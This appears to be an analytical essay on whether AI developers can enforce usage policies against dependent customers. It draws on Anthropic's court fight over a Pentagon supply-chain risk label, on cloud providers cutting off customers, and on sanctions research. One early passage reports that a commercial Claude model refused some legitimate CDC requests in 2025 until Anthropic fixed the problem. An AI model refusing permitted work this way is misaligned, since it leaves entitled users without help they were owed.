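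On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The law in this case is broader than the one in the California case, and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

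Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit majority noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin's order describes one such incident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but Anthropic hadn't adapted this version for national security.

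Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The majority answered that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape how each one behaved. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude altogether to avoid the delay and expense of checking how every contractor used it. On the First Amendment, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

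Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argued that words such as "sabotage" in the statute show that "manipulate" refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

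The two rulings are legally compatible, and the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority thought the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal to agree to its terms. If the majority is right, an AI developer could face exclusion even if it kept its objections private.

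On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports part of Anthropic's case, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

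The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The designation remains in force until the court acts.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

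The government's argument applies even if Anthropic acts reasonably and without malice. An army that plans an operation around software needs to know that the software will work. If the supplier can object halfway through, the commander has to plan for that too. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail.

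The dispute also raises the question of who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a government, and courts can stop it from breaking the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over its lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal.

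The best evidence for the government's fear is a proposal that Michael described in his second declaration. He recalled that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a complete ban. But under a fixed ban, a commander would at least know in advance what Claude isn't available for. If exceptions required a call, a private company would decide, perhaps within minutes, whether a military operation could go ahead as planned.

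Without that proposal, the two limits look much less like a veto over operations. The department knew about them from the start and worked under them for about two years. It could also have used another supplier for surveillance or autonomous weapons and kept Claude for everything else. Anthropic claimed no general right to approve missions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

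The government's rule also has a drawback, because it stops a supplier from prohibiting any lawful use, even one for which its product performs badly. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that Claude would make mistakes. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose should be able to refuse to sell it for that purpose, even if the customer accepts the risk, because the people an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake haven't agreed to it.

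Dependence strengthens the government's argument. A restrictive contract is only an inconvenience to a customer that can replace its supplier in a week, but if replacement takes a year, the restriction may bind the customer in an emergency that neither side foresaw when they signed. The department therefore had good reason to want a second supplier ready, and to stop using Claude if it couldn't accept the terms. Those reasons don't justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated commercial work. Such a ban would have hurt Anthropic without making any military system more reliable.

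### What the case is evidence of

Anthropic and the department were arguing about what future contracts would allow. Anthropic never suspended the department or accused it of breaking the usage policy, and it offered to help with the handover if they couldn't agree. The department then cut off Anthropic. The dispute therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have stopped serving the military if it had discovered, for example, that an agency was using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

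The case shows that a developer may accept a very large loss to keep its usage policy. When Anthropic refused on 26 February, it knew that Hegseth might bar it from all federal work. It later estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. A customer that expected Anthropic to give up its policy whenever a large account was at stake should now be less confident of that.

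Those figures are Anthropic's own, and it had reason to make them large. The government cited reports that the company's revenue kept growing between April and June, but Judge Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic from most of the measures. The cost of the full ban is therefore unknown, though the government never rebutted Anthropic's forecast.

Even a rough version of the forecast shows that an account's size may be a poor guide to the cost of losing it. The agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. If the ban had cost Anthropic $2 billion in 2026, the loss would have been ten times the agreement's maximum value. Most of that loss would have come from other customers that the government could influence.

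A government that publicly punishes one developer may also deter others from imposing limits. Judge Lin thought the measures were meant to make an example of Anthropic, and Judge Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement concerned the same deterrent effect. Developers that watched the dispute may ask for fewer restrictions from the start, which would leave them with fewer rules to enforce later.

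A separate problem is that a government could force a developer to keep supplying its model. The Washington Post reported that the US government would use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic withdrew it. The report would be weak evidence on its own because it relies on one unnamed source, who may have been describing a plan, guessing what officials would do or trying to influence the negotiations.

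If Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude early, the government would very probably have tried to compel it in some way to keep providing it, although nobody can tell whether the courts would have allowed that. In a sworn declaration, Anthropic's head of policy described Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the government didn't dispute her account. Trump publicly threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

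A developer might be willing to suspend service to a customer with such powers and still be unable to do so. Very few customers have them. A bank that wanted to keep using Claude after a suspension would have to persuade a judge to order Anthropic to restore its access, and Anthropic could argue its side before the judge decided.

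## What happened when cloud companies cut off customers

Several cloud companies have had to decide whether to cut off a customer for misuse, a decision Anthropic never faced with the US military. These companies sell storage, computing power and protection against online attacks, and their usage policies resemble those of AI developers. Some of the customers they cut off could hardly operate without them.

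A cloud customer can copy its data to another cloud company, but a suspended Claude customer can't take Claude with it. The cloud cases may therefore make recovery look easier than it would be for a customer that relies on one particular model.

The first three cases below concern misuse, and the last two are linked to sanctions.

| Customer and provider | Dependence | What the provider withdrew | Notice | Where the customer went | Cost to the provider |
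|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200, Israeli military intelligence (Microsoft, 2025) | High for mass storage | Some storage and AI services | Several days, after seven weeks of publicity | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | Probably some defence business |
| Parler, a social network (Amazon, 2021) | Almost total | All hosting | About a day | A small hosting company, after five weeks offline | One small account and a lawsuit |
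| Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum (Cloudflare, 2022) | High, because of constant attacks | Protection against attacks | Little or none | A Russian competitor, then its own defences | One customer |
| Chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (Microsoft, 2025) | Moderate | One email account, though Microsoft disputes its role | Unclear | A Swiss email service | The court's office software business |
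| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner (Microsoft, 2025) | High for office work | Email and other office services | None, according to Nayara | An Indian email service, until Microsoft restored access | A lawsuit and lost trust |

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area for the unit inside Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was using it to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (+972 Magazine, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*). Three Israeli intelligence sources said the military had used the archive to plan airstrikes.

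Unit 8200 needed Microsoft mainly for storage, because its own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure could hold those of millions. Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, but Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the surveillance archive at up to 8,000 terabytes.

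One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost much less than moving the data to Microsoft. If so, Unit 8200 could have replaced Azure, but doing so would have taken money and time. The unit also had some warning, because Israel's Justice Ministry had pointed out in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The unit went ahead anyway, perhaps because it thought a cutoff was unlikely or that it could cope with one.

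In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft denies that its leaders knew about the surveillance and says Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

#### How Microsoft found the breach

Microsoft had already investigated once, after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). The company acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. But it also failed to find the recordings, which were on Microsoft's servers.

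On 15 August, nine days after the press reports, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators never opened the Israeli Defense Ministry's files, because the company doesn't read customers' content in this type of investigation. They instead examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get.

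A cloud company can tell from its business records that a customer is storing an enormous amount of audio, but not whose conversations the customer has recorded. Without the journalists' sources, Microsoft would probably have struggled to tell lawful recordings of suspects from surveillance of a whole population. An AI developer that promises not to read a customer's prompts would have a similar problem.

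Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that senior figures at Microsoft worried that some employees of its Israeli subsidiary hadn't been fully open about what they knew. The inquiry also looked at whether employees felt torn between Microsoft and the Israeli military. Several had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists. A supplier's local staff are often best placed to notice misuse, but they may sympathise with the customer or depend on it for sales.

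#### What Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft told the ministry in mid-September that it would disable certain services, and announced the decision on 25 September, 50 days after the press reports. It stopped specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying the ministry with other software, cloud services and AI translation, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the rules.

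Microsoft suspended only part of its service to the ministry, a large and powerful customer. This makes the case the closest precedent for what an AI developer might do to a bank or a government agency. The limited suspension was possible partly because the project had its own subscriptions, which Microsoft could disable without affecting the ministry's other work.

Microsoft's cutoff probably did little to stop the surveillance, because Unit 8200 may already have emptied the storage by the time Microsoft disabled it. The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August reports, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. Their intelligence sources said the unit planned to store the recordings on Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't respond to the Guardian's questions.

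Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did not damage operations (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). They had an obvious reason to play down any damage. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that analysts did not expect the cutoff to paralyse the unit, but that the unit might analyse intelligence less efficiently for a while. The recordings were easy to copy, but any tools the unit had built around Azure's AI services would have taken longer to replace.

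Microsoft's slow investigation in effect gave the unit seven weeks to wind down while it still had access to the service. A faster suspension would have disrupted the unit more, but Microsoft would have had to act on press reports before checking them. Microsoft could have frozen the disputed subscriptions during the review, but that would have risked interrupting a military operation over an allegation that might have proved false.

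#### What it cost Microsoft

The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported commercial consequences for Microsoft. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) cited estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one. *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (August 2026) described the company's image in Israel as at a low.

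Microsoft might have lost much of this business anyway. It lost Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, to Amazon and Google in 2021, and ministries had been moving to those two companies since. The suspension may have sped up the move, but the reports don't separate its effect from the effect of losing the contract.

Keeping Unit 8200 as a customer had also become a problem for Microsoft. Protesters occupied Smith's office in August 2025, and a group of 60 investors had asked the company to review how it monitored misuse. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the group's shares were worth only $80 million, a tiny fraction of Microsoft's value, and that shareholders later rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks. Legal trouble was probably a bigger worry. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft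 Israel?* suggests that the company feared lawsuits and fines in Europe, where the recordings were stored. Publicity can therefore affect a supplier's decision by making it riskier to do nothing.

Some critics thought Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and government. Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel and Windows. A sensible answer would depend on how much each product contributes to the misuse and how much legitimate work would stop without it. Azure stored the recordings and helped analyse them, whereas an office uses Windows for almost everything.

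#### Later developments

Microsoft completed its inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews as projects or political conditions change, and closer control over employees who hold foreign security clearances. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. By then, the head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers had left. Globes linked their departures to the investigation, though Microsoft's summary doesn't mention the departures.

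The new measures may help Microsoft notice warning signs, but the company still doesn't monitor what customers run on its cloud. On 7 December 2026, the advocacy groups The Rights Forum and Eko asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on a whistleblower's evidence.

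Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that the app requires permit holders to confirm their return to the West Bank with a selfie and their location. The groups say it could also track people around the clock, but don't claim to have proved that anyone uses it that way. Microsoft said it would investigate and answer the regulator's questions. As in 2025, outsiders seem to have found the alleged misuse before Microsoft did.

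### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, depended on its provider even more than Unit 8200 did. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosted the whole service. After supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler on 9 January that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. AWS said it had alerted Parler to 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks, and that Parler couldn't keep such posts off its site.

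Parler had prepared for being cut off by avoiding tools that worked only on Amazon's cloud, according to its chief executive, John Matze. He expected the site to be offline for up to a week, but it was offline for about five weeks, until 15 February, when it returned with the help of SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles. Much of the delay came from having to find companies willing to serve it. Matze said other suppliers had abandoned Parler at the same time as Amazon.

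A customer that can technically move to another supplier may still be stuck if every supplier refuses it. If Anthropic publicly suspended a company for helping to plan violence, OpenAI and Google might not want that company either. A customer would have a better chance of finding a replacement if it had been suspended over a disputed rule, or if it could run an open-source model itself. Unit 8200 reportedly had no trouble finding another supplier, although Amazon never confirmed that it accepted the unit's recordings.

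Parler sued AWS on 11 January and asked for an order restoring its service. It argued that AWS had treated it more harshly than Twitter, another AWS customer, and that the contract gave Parler 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the order on 21 January. She found that the contract also let AWS suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rules, and that Parler hadn't denied breaking them. She also rejected the idea that making AWS host violent content was in the public interest.

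The decision is encouraging for a developer worried about an emergency court order to restore access, because Parler argued that its survival was at stake and still lost. But it was one ruling about one contract, and the evidence was unusually visible. An AI developer relying on confidential logs might have a harder time defending a cutoff, especially if the customer were a hospital whose patients would suffer.

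AWS lost very little money by cutting off Parler, which was a small account for a company with about $45 billion in sales in 2020. Continuing to host Parler would have kept AWS at the centre of a national scandal. Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores, so Parler's later difficulties can't be blamed on the hosting cutoff alone.

### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms was an online forum whose members organised harassment campaigns, often against transgender people. Cloudflare protected the site from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working, but didn't store its pages. The forum had so many enemies that it could hardly stay online without that protection.

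*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes what happened when Cloudflare dropped the forum Kiwi Farms. Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian streamer whom the forum had targeted, began campaigning for Cloudflare to drop it on 22 August 2022, and Cloudflare did so 12 days later, on 3 September. Kiwi Farms moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it on 5 September.

Kiwi Farms was intermittently offline for several weeks, and part of its activity moved to Telegram. It eventually found other internet providers to carry its traffic and was stable again from October. Users came back quickly once the main site returned, but the forum's traffic, posts and active users settled at only about half their earlier levels.

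The researchers concluded that the campaign had failed, because the forum and its abusive material survived. Halving the forum's activity might still have spared some people from harassment. The researchers couldn't isolate Cloudflare's contribution, since several companies acted over those months. Their findings suggest that a determined customer can survive losing a supplier that had looked essential, and that people may return to a service that has been offline for weeks.

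#### Should basic infrastructure stay neutral?

Three days before it dropped Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare explained why it would rarely drop a site. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, and its head of public policy, Alissa Starzak, compared its security services to a telephone line, which a phone company doesn't disconnect because a customer has awful opinions. They accepted that a company hosting content has more reason to remove it, but thought that companies providing basic protection should generally leave such decisions to courts and governments.

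Cloudflare also had evidence that one cutoff leads to demands for others. It had dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the message board 8chan in 2019. Afterwards, the company wrote, authoritarian governments made many more requests for it to stop protecting human rights organisations. When its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the decision to block Kiwi Farms, he called it dangerous but said threats to people's lives had escalated faster than the police could respond.

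The main reply is that a service can help its customer hurt other people. Cloudflare's role went beyond that of a telephone line carrying an insult, because it was keeping a site online where people organised harassment. Waiting for a court can leave a victim in danger for months, and a company that knows what its service makes possible isn't neutral when it refuses to act.

Cloudflare's argument is weaker for AI developers. Its network passes on material that other people have written, while an AI model produces the answers itself. If Claude helps someone write a threatening letter, Anthropic is much more involved than Cloudflare would be by delivering it. Anthropic can also change how Claude responds, so it has options besides serving the customer fully and cutting the customer off.

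The warning about governments applies more directly to AI. Once a developer shows it can remove one customer, governments may soon ask it to remove journalists or opposition parties. Clear rules and a right of appeal would make such requests easier to refuse, because the developer could point out that the customer hadn't broken any rule.

Cloudflare's reversal is also a reason to give less weight to a supplier's public statements. Its customers could have read its 31 August post as a promise never to drop Kiwi Farms, but it dropped the forum that same week. If an AI developer promises continuity, its customers shouldn't assume it would keep that promise in a public emergency.

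### Two cutoffs linked to sanctions

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft confirmed that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

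These versions may be compatible. Khan lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs, but who made the decision remains disputed. If the court disconnected Khan because it feared losing all of Microsoft's services, its dependence made it give way before Microsoft had to cut off anyone else. If Microsoft insisted on the disconnection, it suspended one person while trying to protect the court.

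The court decided to become less dependent on Microsoft. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The loss of one email account was probably only part of the reason, since the court also feared wider American sanctions.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended services to the company on 22 July. Employees lost access to Outlook email and the meeting software Teams. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to make Microsoft restore the services, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft said it was talking to the European Union about keeping the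 services running.

Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, and Nayara ended the case. Nayara had meanwhile moved its email to the Indian company Rediff. Its refinery kept running, although buyers and shipping companies began to avoid it because of the sanctions. The staff could work around the loss of email, but it would have been harder to work around the loss of an AI model that controlled the refining process.

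Microsoft suspended Nayara four days after the sanctions, but took 50 days to act against Unit 8200. Nayara was on a published sanctions list, so Microsoft had nothing to investigate and risked penalties if it kept serving the company. As with the withdrawal of Fable 5, the speed is weak evidence of how the provider would enforce its own usage policy.

In April 2025, before the reports about Khan, Microsoft had tried to reassure its European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Such promises help win cautious customers, but they make a supplier's threats to cut off service harder to believe. An AI developer could promise to resist political orders while reserving the right to suspend customers that break its rules, though customers might not trust it to keep the two kinds of suspension separate.

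### How far the cases apply to AI developers

AWS cut Parler off with about a day's notice, which is a serious problem for the illustrative model's assumption that a developer never cuts off a fully dependent customer. But most of the usual reasons for reluctance were weak here. Parler paid AWS little and couldn't retaliate effectively, and its failure didn't endanger people as a hospital's would.

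Microsoft withdrew only part of its service from the Israeli military, a much more valuable and powerful customer than Parler. This might suggest that large customers get gentler treatment, but the cases also differed in a practical way. Unit 8200's archive was one project among many, so Microsoft could suspend service to it separately. AWS had no such option because the violent posts were spread throughout Parler's only product.

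In all three misuse cases, the provider acted after the misuse had become a public controversy. Cloudflare had protected Kiwi Farms for years and acted 12 days after Sorrenti's campaign began. AWS had complained about posts on Parler for weeks but suspended the site only after the attack on the Capitol. Publicity clearly mattered in the Unit 8200 case, because Microsoft's first review found no breach and its second began with the journalists' evidence.

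Quick, private cutoffs are missing from the public record, as they are for AI developers, so cloud companies may look slower and more dependent on publicity than they are. Decisions to do nothing are missing too, and they matter more for judging whether a company's threat to cut off customers is believable. Suppose a cloud company confirms 20 serious breaches by large customers and suspends three of them. The public might learn of all three suspensions and none of the other 17 cases. Someone who studied only the suspensions would wrongly conclude that the company usually enforces its rules against large customers.

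Comparing Microsoft with its competitors hints at what such a record leaves out. The digital rights group EFF points out that Google and Amazon also serve the Israeli Defense Ministry but haven't responded to criticism as Microsoft did. Semafor's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military unit from cloud services* likewise describes American technology companies as hesitant to stop doing business with the Israeli military. This doesn't prove that either company ignored a breach it had found, since they may have found none. Their Nimbus contract also reportedly makes it harder for them to withdraw services.

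## What sanctions and export controls show about threats to cut supply

Governments threaten to cut off trade much more often than AI developers are known to threaten their large customers, and researchers have catalogued over a thousand of these government threats. They call the government making the threat the sender and the country it threatens the target. The catalogues include threats that worked without the sender carrying them out, which are missing from the public record on AI developers and cloud companies.

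### How often threats succeed

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in the other 567. About half of the cases were trade disputes. The success rate depends heavily on which cases are included. The table counts a case as a success if the target gave in at least partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement.

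| Cases | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 576 | 1,412 | 41% |
| All cases with a known outcome | 576 | 1,024 | 56% |
| Sanctions that the sender imposed | 314 | 845 | 37% |
| Cases that ended at the threat stage | 262 | 567 | 46% |
| All threats, including those the sender carried out | 262 | About 1,050 | 25% |

The 46% figure overstates how often threats work, because it leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. The last row includes those threats. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that about 75% of the cases involved a threat. With the failed threats included, an explicit threat alone brought a concession about a quarter of the time.

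The same numbers show roughly how often governments back down. Of the about 790 threats that brought no concession, senders carried out around 490, or about 60%. The other 300 or so lapsed or had no recorded result. As far as the records show, a target that made no concession therefore had perhaps a two in five chance of escaping sanctions.

Newer datasets are harder to use for this purpose. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Global Sanctions Database, which has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 but covers only sanctions that governments imposed. Of the 455 cases that aimed to protect human rights, around 40% ended in full or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, and the remaining 40% are still in force. These outcomes come from public documents and the sanctioning governments' own announcements, and a government that wants to drop a sanction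 has good reason to say it worked.

### Why imposed sanctions look weak

Governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that are hard to coerce, because the others tend to give in when threatened. Suppose a government threatens to cut off 100 countries, of which 60 would give in if cut off and 40 never would. If 50 of the 60 give in to the threat, the government imposes sanctions on the remaining 50 countries, and only 10 of those give in. Someone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although the policy worked on 60% of its targets.

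This selection effect may explain why American sanctions have a worse record than European ones. Weber and Schneider studied 326 threatened and imposed sanctions from 1989 to 2015 and found that the EU and the UN appeared more successful than the United States. In a doctoral dissertation, Weber argues that American threats are more credible because a president can act alone, whereas EU members have to agree. Countries that would yield to the United States do so early, so it imposes sanctions on the stubborn ones.

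There may be a similar reason why no large, deeply integrated AI customer is publicly known to have been suspended. If a bank stops a prohibited use as soon as Anthropic warns it, Anthropic has no reason to suspend the bank. But the public record would look the same if Anthropic never made such threats. Felbermayr and colleagues add that senders have to impose sanctions on defiant targets fairly regularly, or their threats stop being credible. Walentek and colleagues found that each step up a three-point scale rating a sender's record of commitment roughly doubled the odds that a threat would work.

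### Dependence and the sender's own losses

Threats work better when a cutoff would cost the target more. The dataset that Morgan and colleagues compiled grades the expected cost as minor, major or severe, based on news coverage of each threat. Using these grades, Walentek and colleagues found that, among cases that ended at the threat stage, each step up in cost multiplied the odds of success by almost six. A threat with a 30% chance of success if the expected cost were minor would have about a 70% chance if it were major.

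In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested this more thoroughly on an earlier version of the data. They ran a regression for every combination of 18 possible explanations for success, 262,143 in all. High costs to the target predicted success whichever other factors they included, for both threats and imposed sanctions.

The evidence on trade dependence is less consistent. Walentek and colleagues found that threats work better against countries that do more of their trade with the sender. Bapat and colleagues found a connection between trade dependence and the success of imposed sanctions, but no clear connection for threats. The two studies may not conflict, because Bapat and colleagues compared trade with the size of the target's economy instead of its total trade, and counted threats that the sender later carried out as failures. Total trade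 is also a crude measure, because sanctions usually cover only part of it.

Neither study found the drop at very high dependence that the illustrative model predicts, but neither was well suited to detecting it. The averages that Walentek and colleagues report imply that only about 3% of the expected costs were severe.

The evidence on the sender's costs is even thinner. Bapat and colleagues found that these costs had no systematic effect on success. But among the cases where the full dataset grades the sender's expected costs, only about 5% are graded above minor. The data therefore include almost no cases comparable to a developer that would lose a tenth of its revenue by suspending a customer.

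Governments seem to avoid putting themselves in that position. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions usually do little lasting damage to the countries that impose them, partly because those countries tend to be larger than their targets and can choose when and how to act. Governments have also largely stopped using complete trade bans, which affected 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s and have affected less than 0.1% since 2003. Most sanctions now restrict finance, travel or arms, which causes less collateral damage, much like a developer suspending one workload.

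### ZTE: a ban that stopped the company

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE relied on American chips and software for its phones and network equipment. It conspired for years to break the American embargo on Iran, and in 2017 it agreed to a combined penalty of $1.19 billion (Federal Register, 2018). The settlement also banned ZTE from receiving American exports for seven years, but the Commerce Department suspended the ban on condition that ZTE committed no more violations (Federal Register, 2018).

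ZTE then admitted in March 2018 that it had lied about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) dates one of the false letters to July 2017, four months after the settlement. ZTE lied even though it was under threat of a ban that could destroy the company. It may have expected nobody to check, or it may have doubted that the department would impose the ban.

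The department activated the ban on 15 April. On 9 May, ZTE told investors that its main operating activities had stopped. Four days later, President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business quickly, because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. He soon linked the case to his trade negotiations with China and pointed out that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies.

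In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and to put $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the rules again. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) reported that ZTE also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership, and that the ban would stay in place until the company had met its obligations. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department issued a temporary authorisation on 2 July for work such as maintaining existing networks and phones. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

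ZTE paid more under the new settlement than under the old one, so the new terms were softer only in that they ended a seven-year ban after three months. The replacement penalty had three parts, according to a department description quoted by the trade publication RCR Wireless: a suspended ban, $400 million in escrow and a compliance team "selected by and answerable to the ...". This penalty was probably easier to enforce, because the government could take the escrow money without stopping ZTE's factories. The escrow works like the customer bond that bargaining theory suggests, except that the bureau itself decides whether ZTE forfeits the money.

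### Rusal: a penalty that hit its customers

On 6 April 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal. The Treasury cited Russia's "malign activity" around the world. Americans could no longer do business with Rusal, and foreign companies that did risked penalties.

Rusal produced about 6% of the world's aluminium. The London Metal Exchange stopped accepting Rusal's new metal, and aluminium prices rose by roughly 30% in two weeks. The company also owned a large refinery in Ireland that supplied European smelters with alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Factories that had no connection with Deripaska faced shortages.

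The Treasury had issued general licences alongside the sanctions. These are published permissions that let anyone who meets their terms do otherwise prohibited business without applying individually. The first gave companies until 5 June to finish or wind down existing contracts with Rusal. On 23 April, the Treasury extended the deadline to 23 October, citing the impact on America's partners and allies. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the government was not targeting the people who depended on Rusal.

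A few days later, Deripaska agreed in principle to give up his majority stake in EN+, Rusal's parent company. He eventually cut his stake from about 70% to just under 45%, and both companies accepted more independent directors and regular reporting to the Treasury. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on the companies on 27 January 2019 but kept those on Deripaska.

Officially, the Treasury lifted the sanctions because the companies had ended Deripaska's control. That was a real concession, and it narrowed the penalty to the man the Treasury objected to. But before Deripaska had made any public concession, when the aluminium market was in turmoil, the Treasury had already signalled that it might lift the sanctions. Many members of Congress thought the deal left him too much influence, and the House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions.

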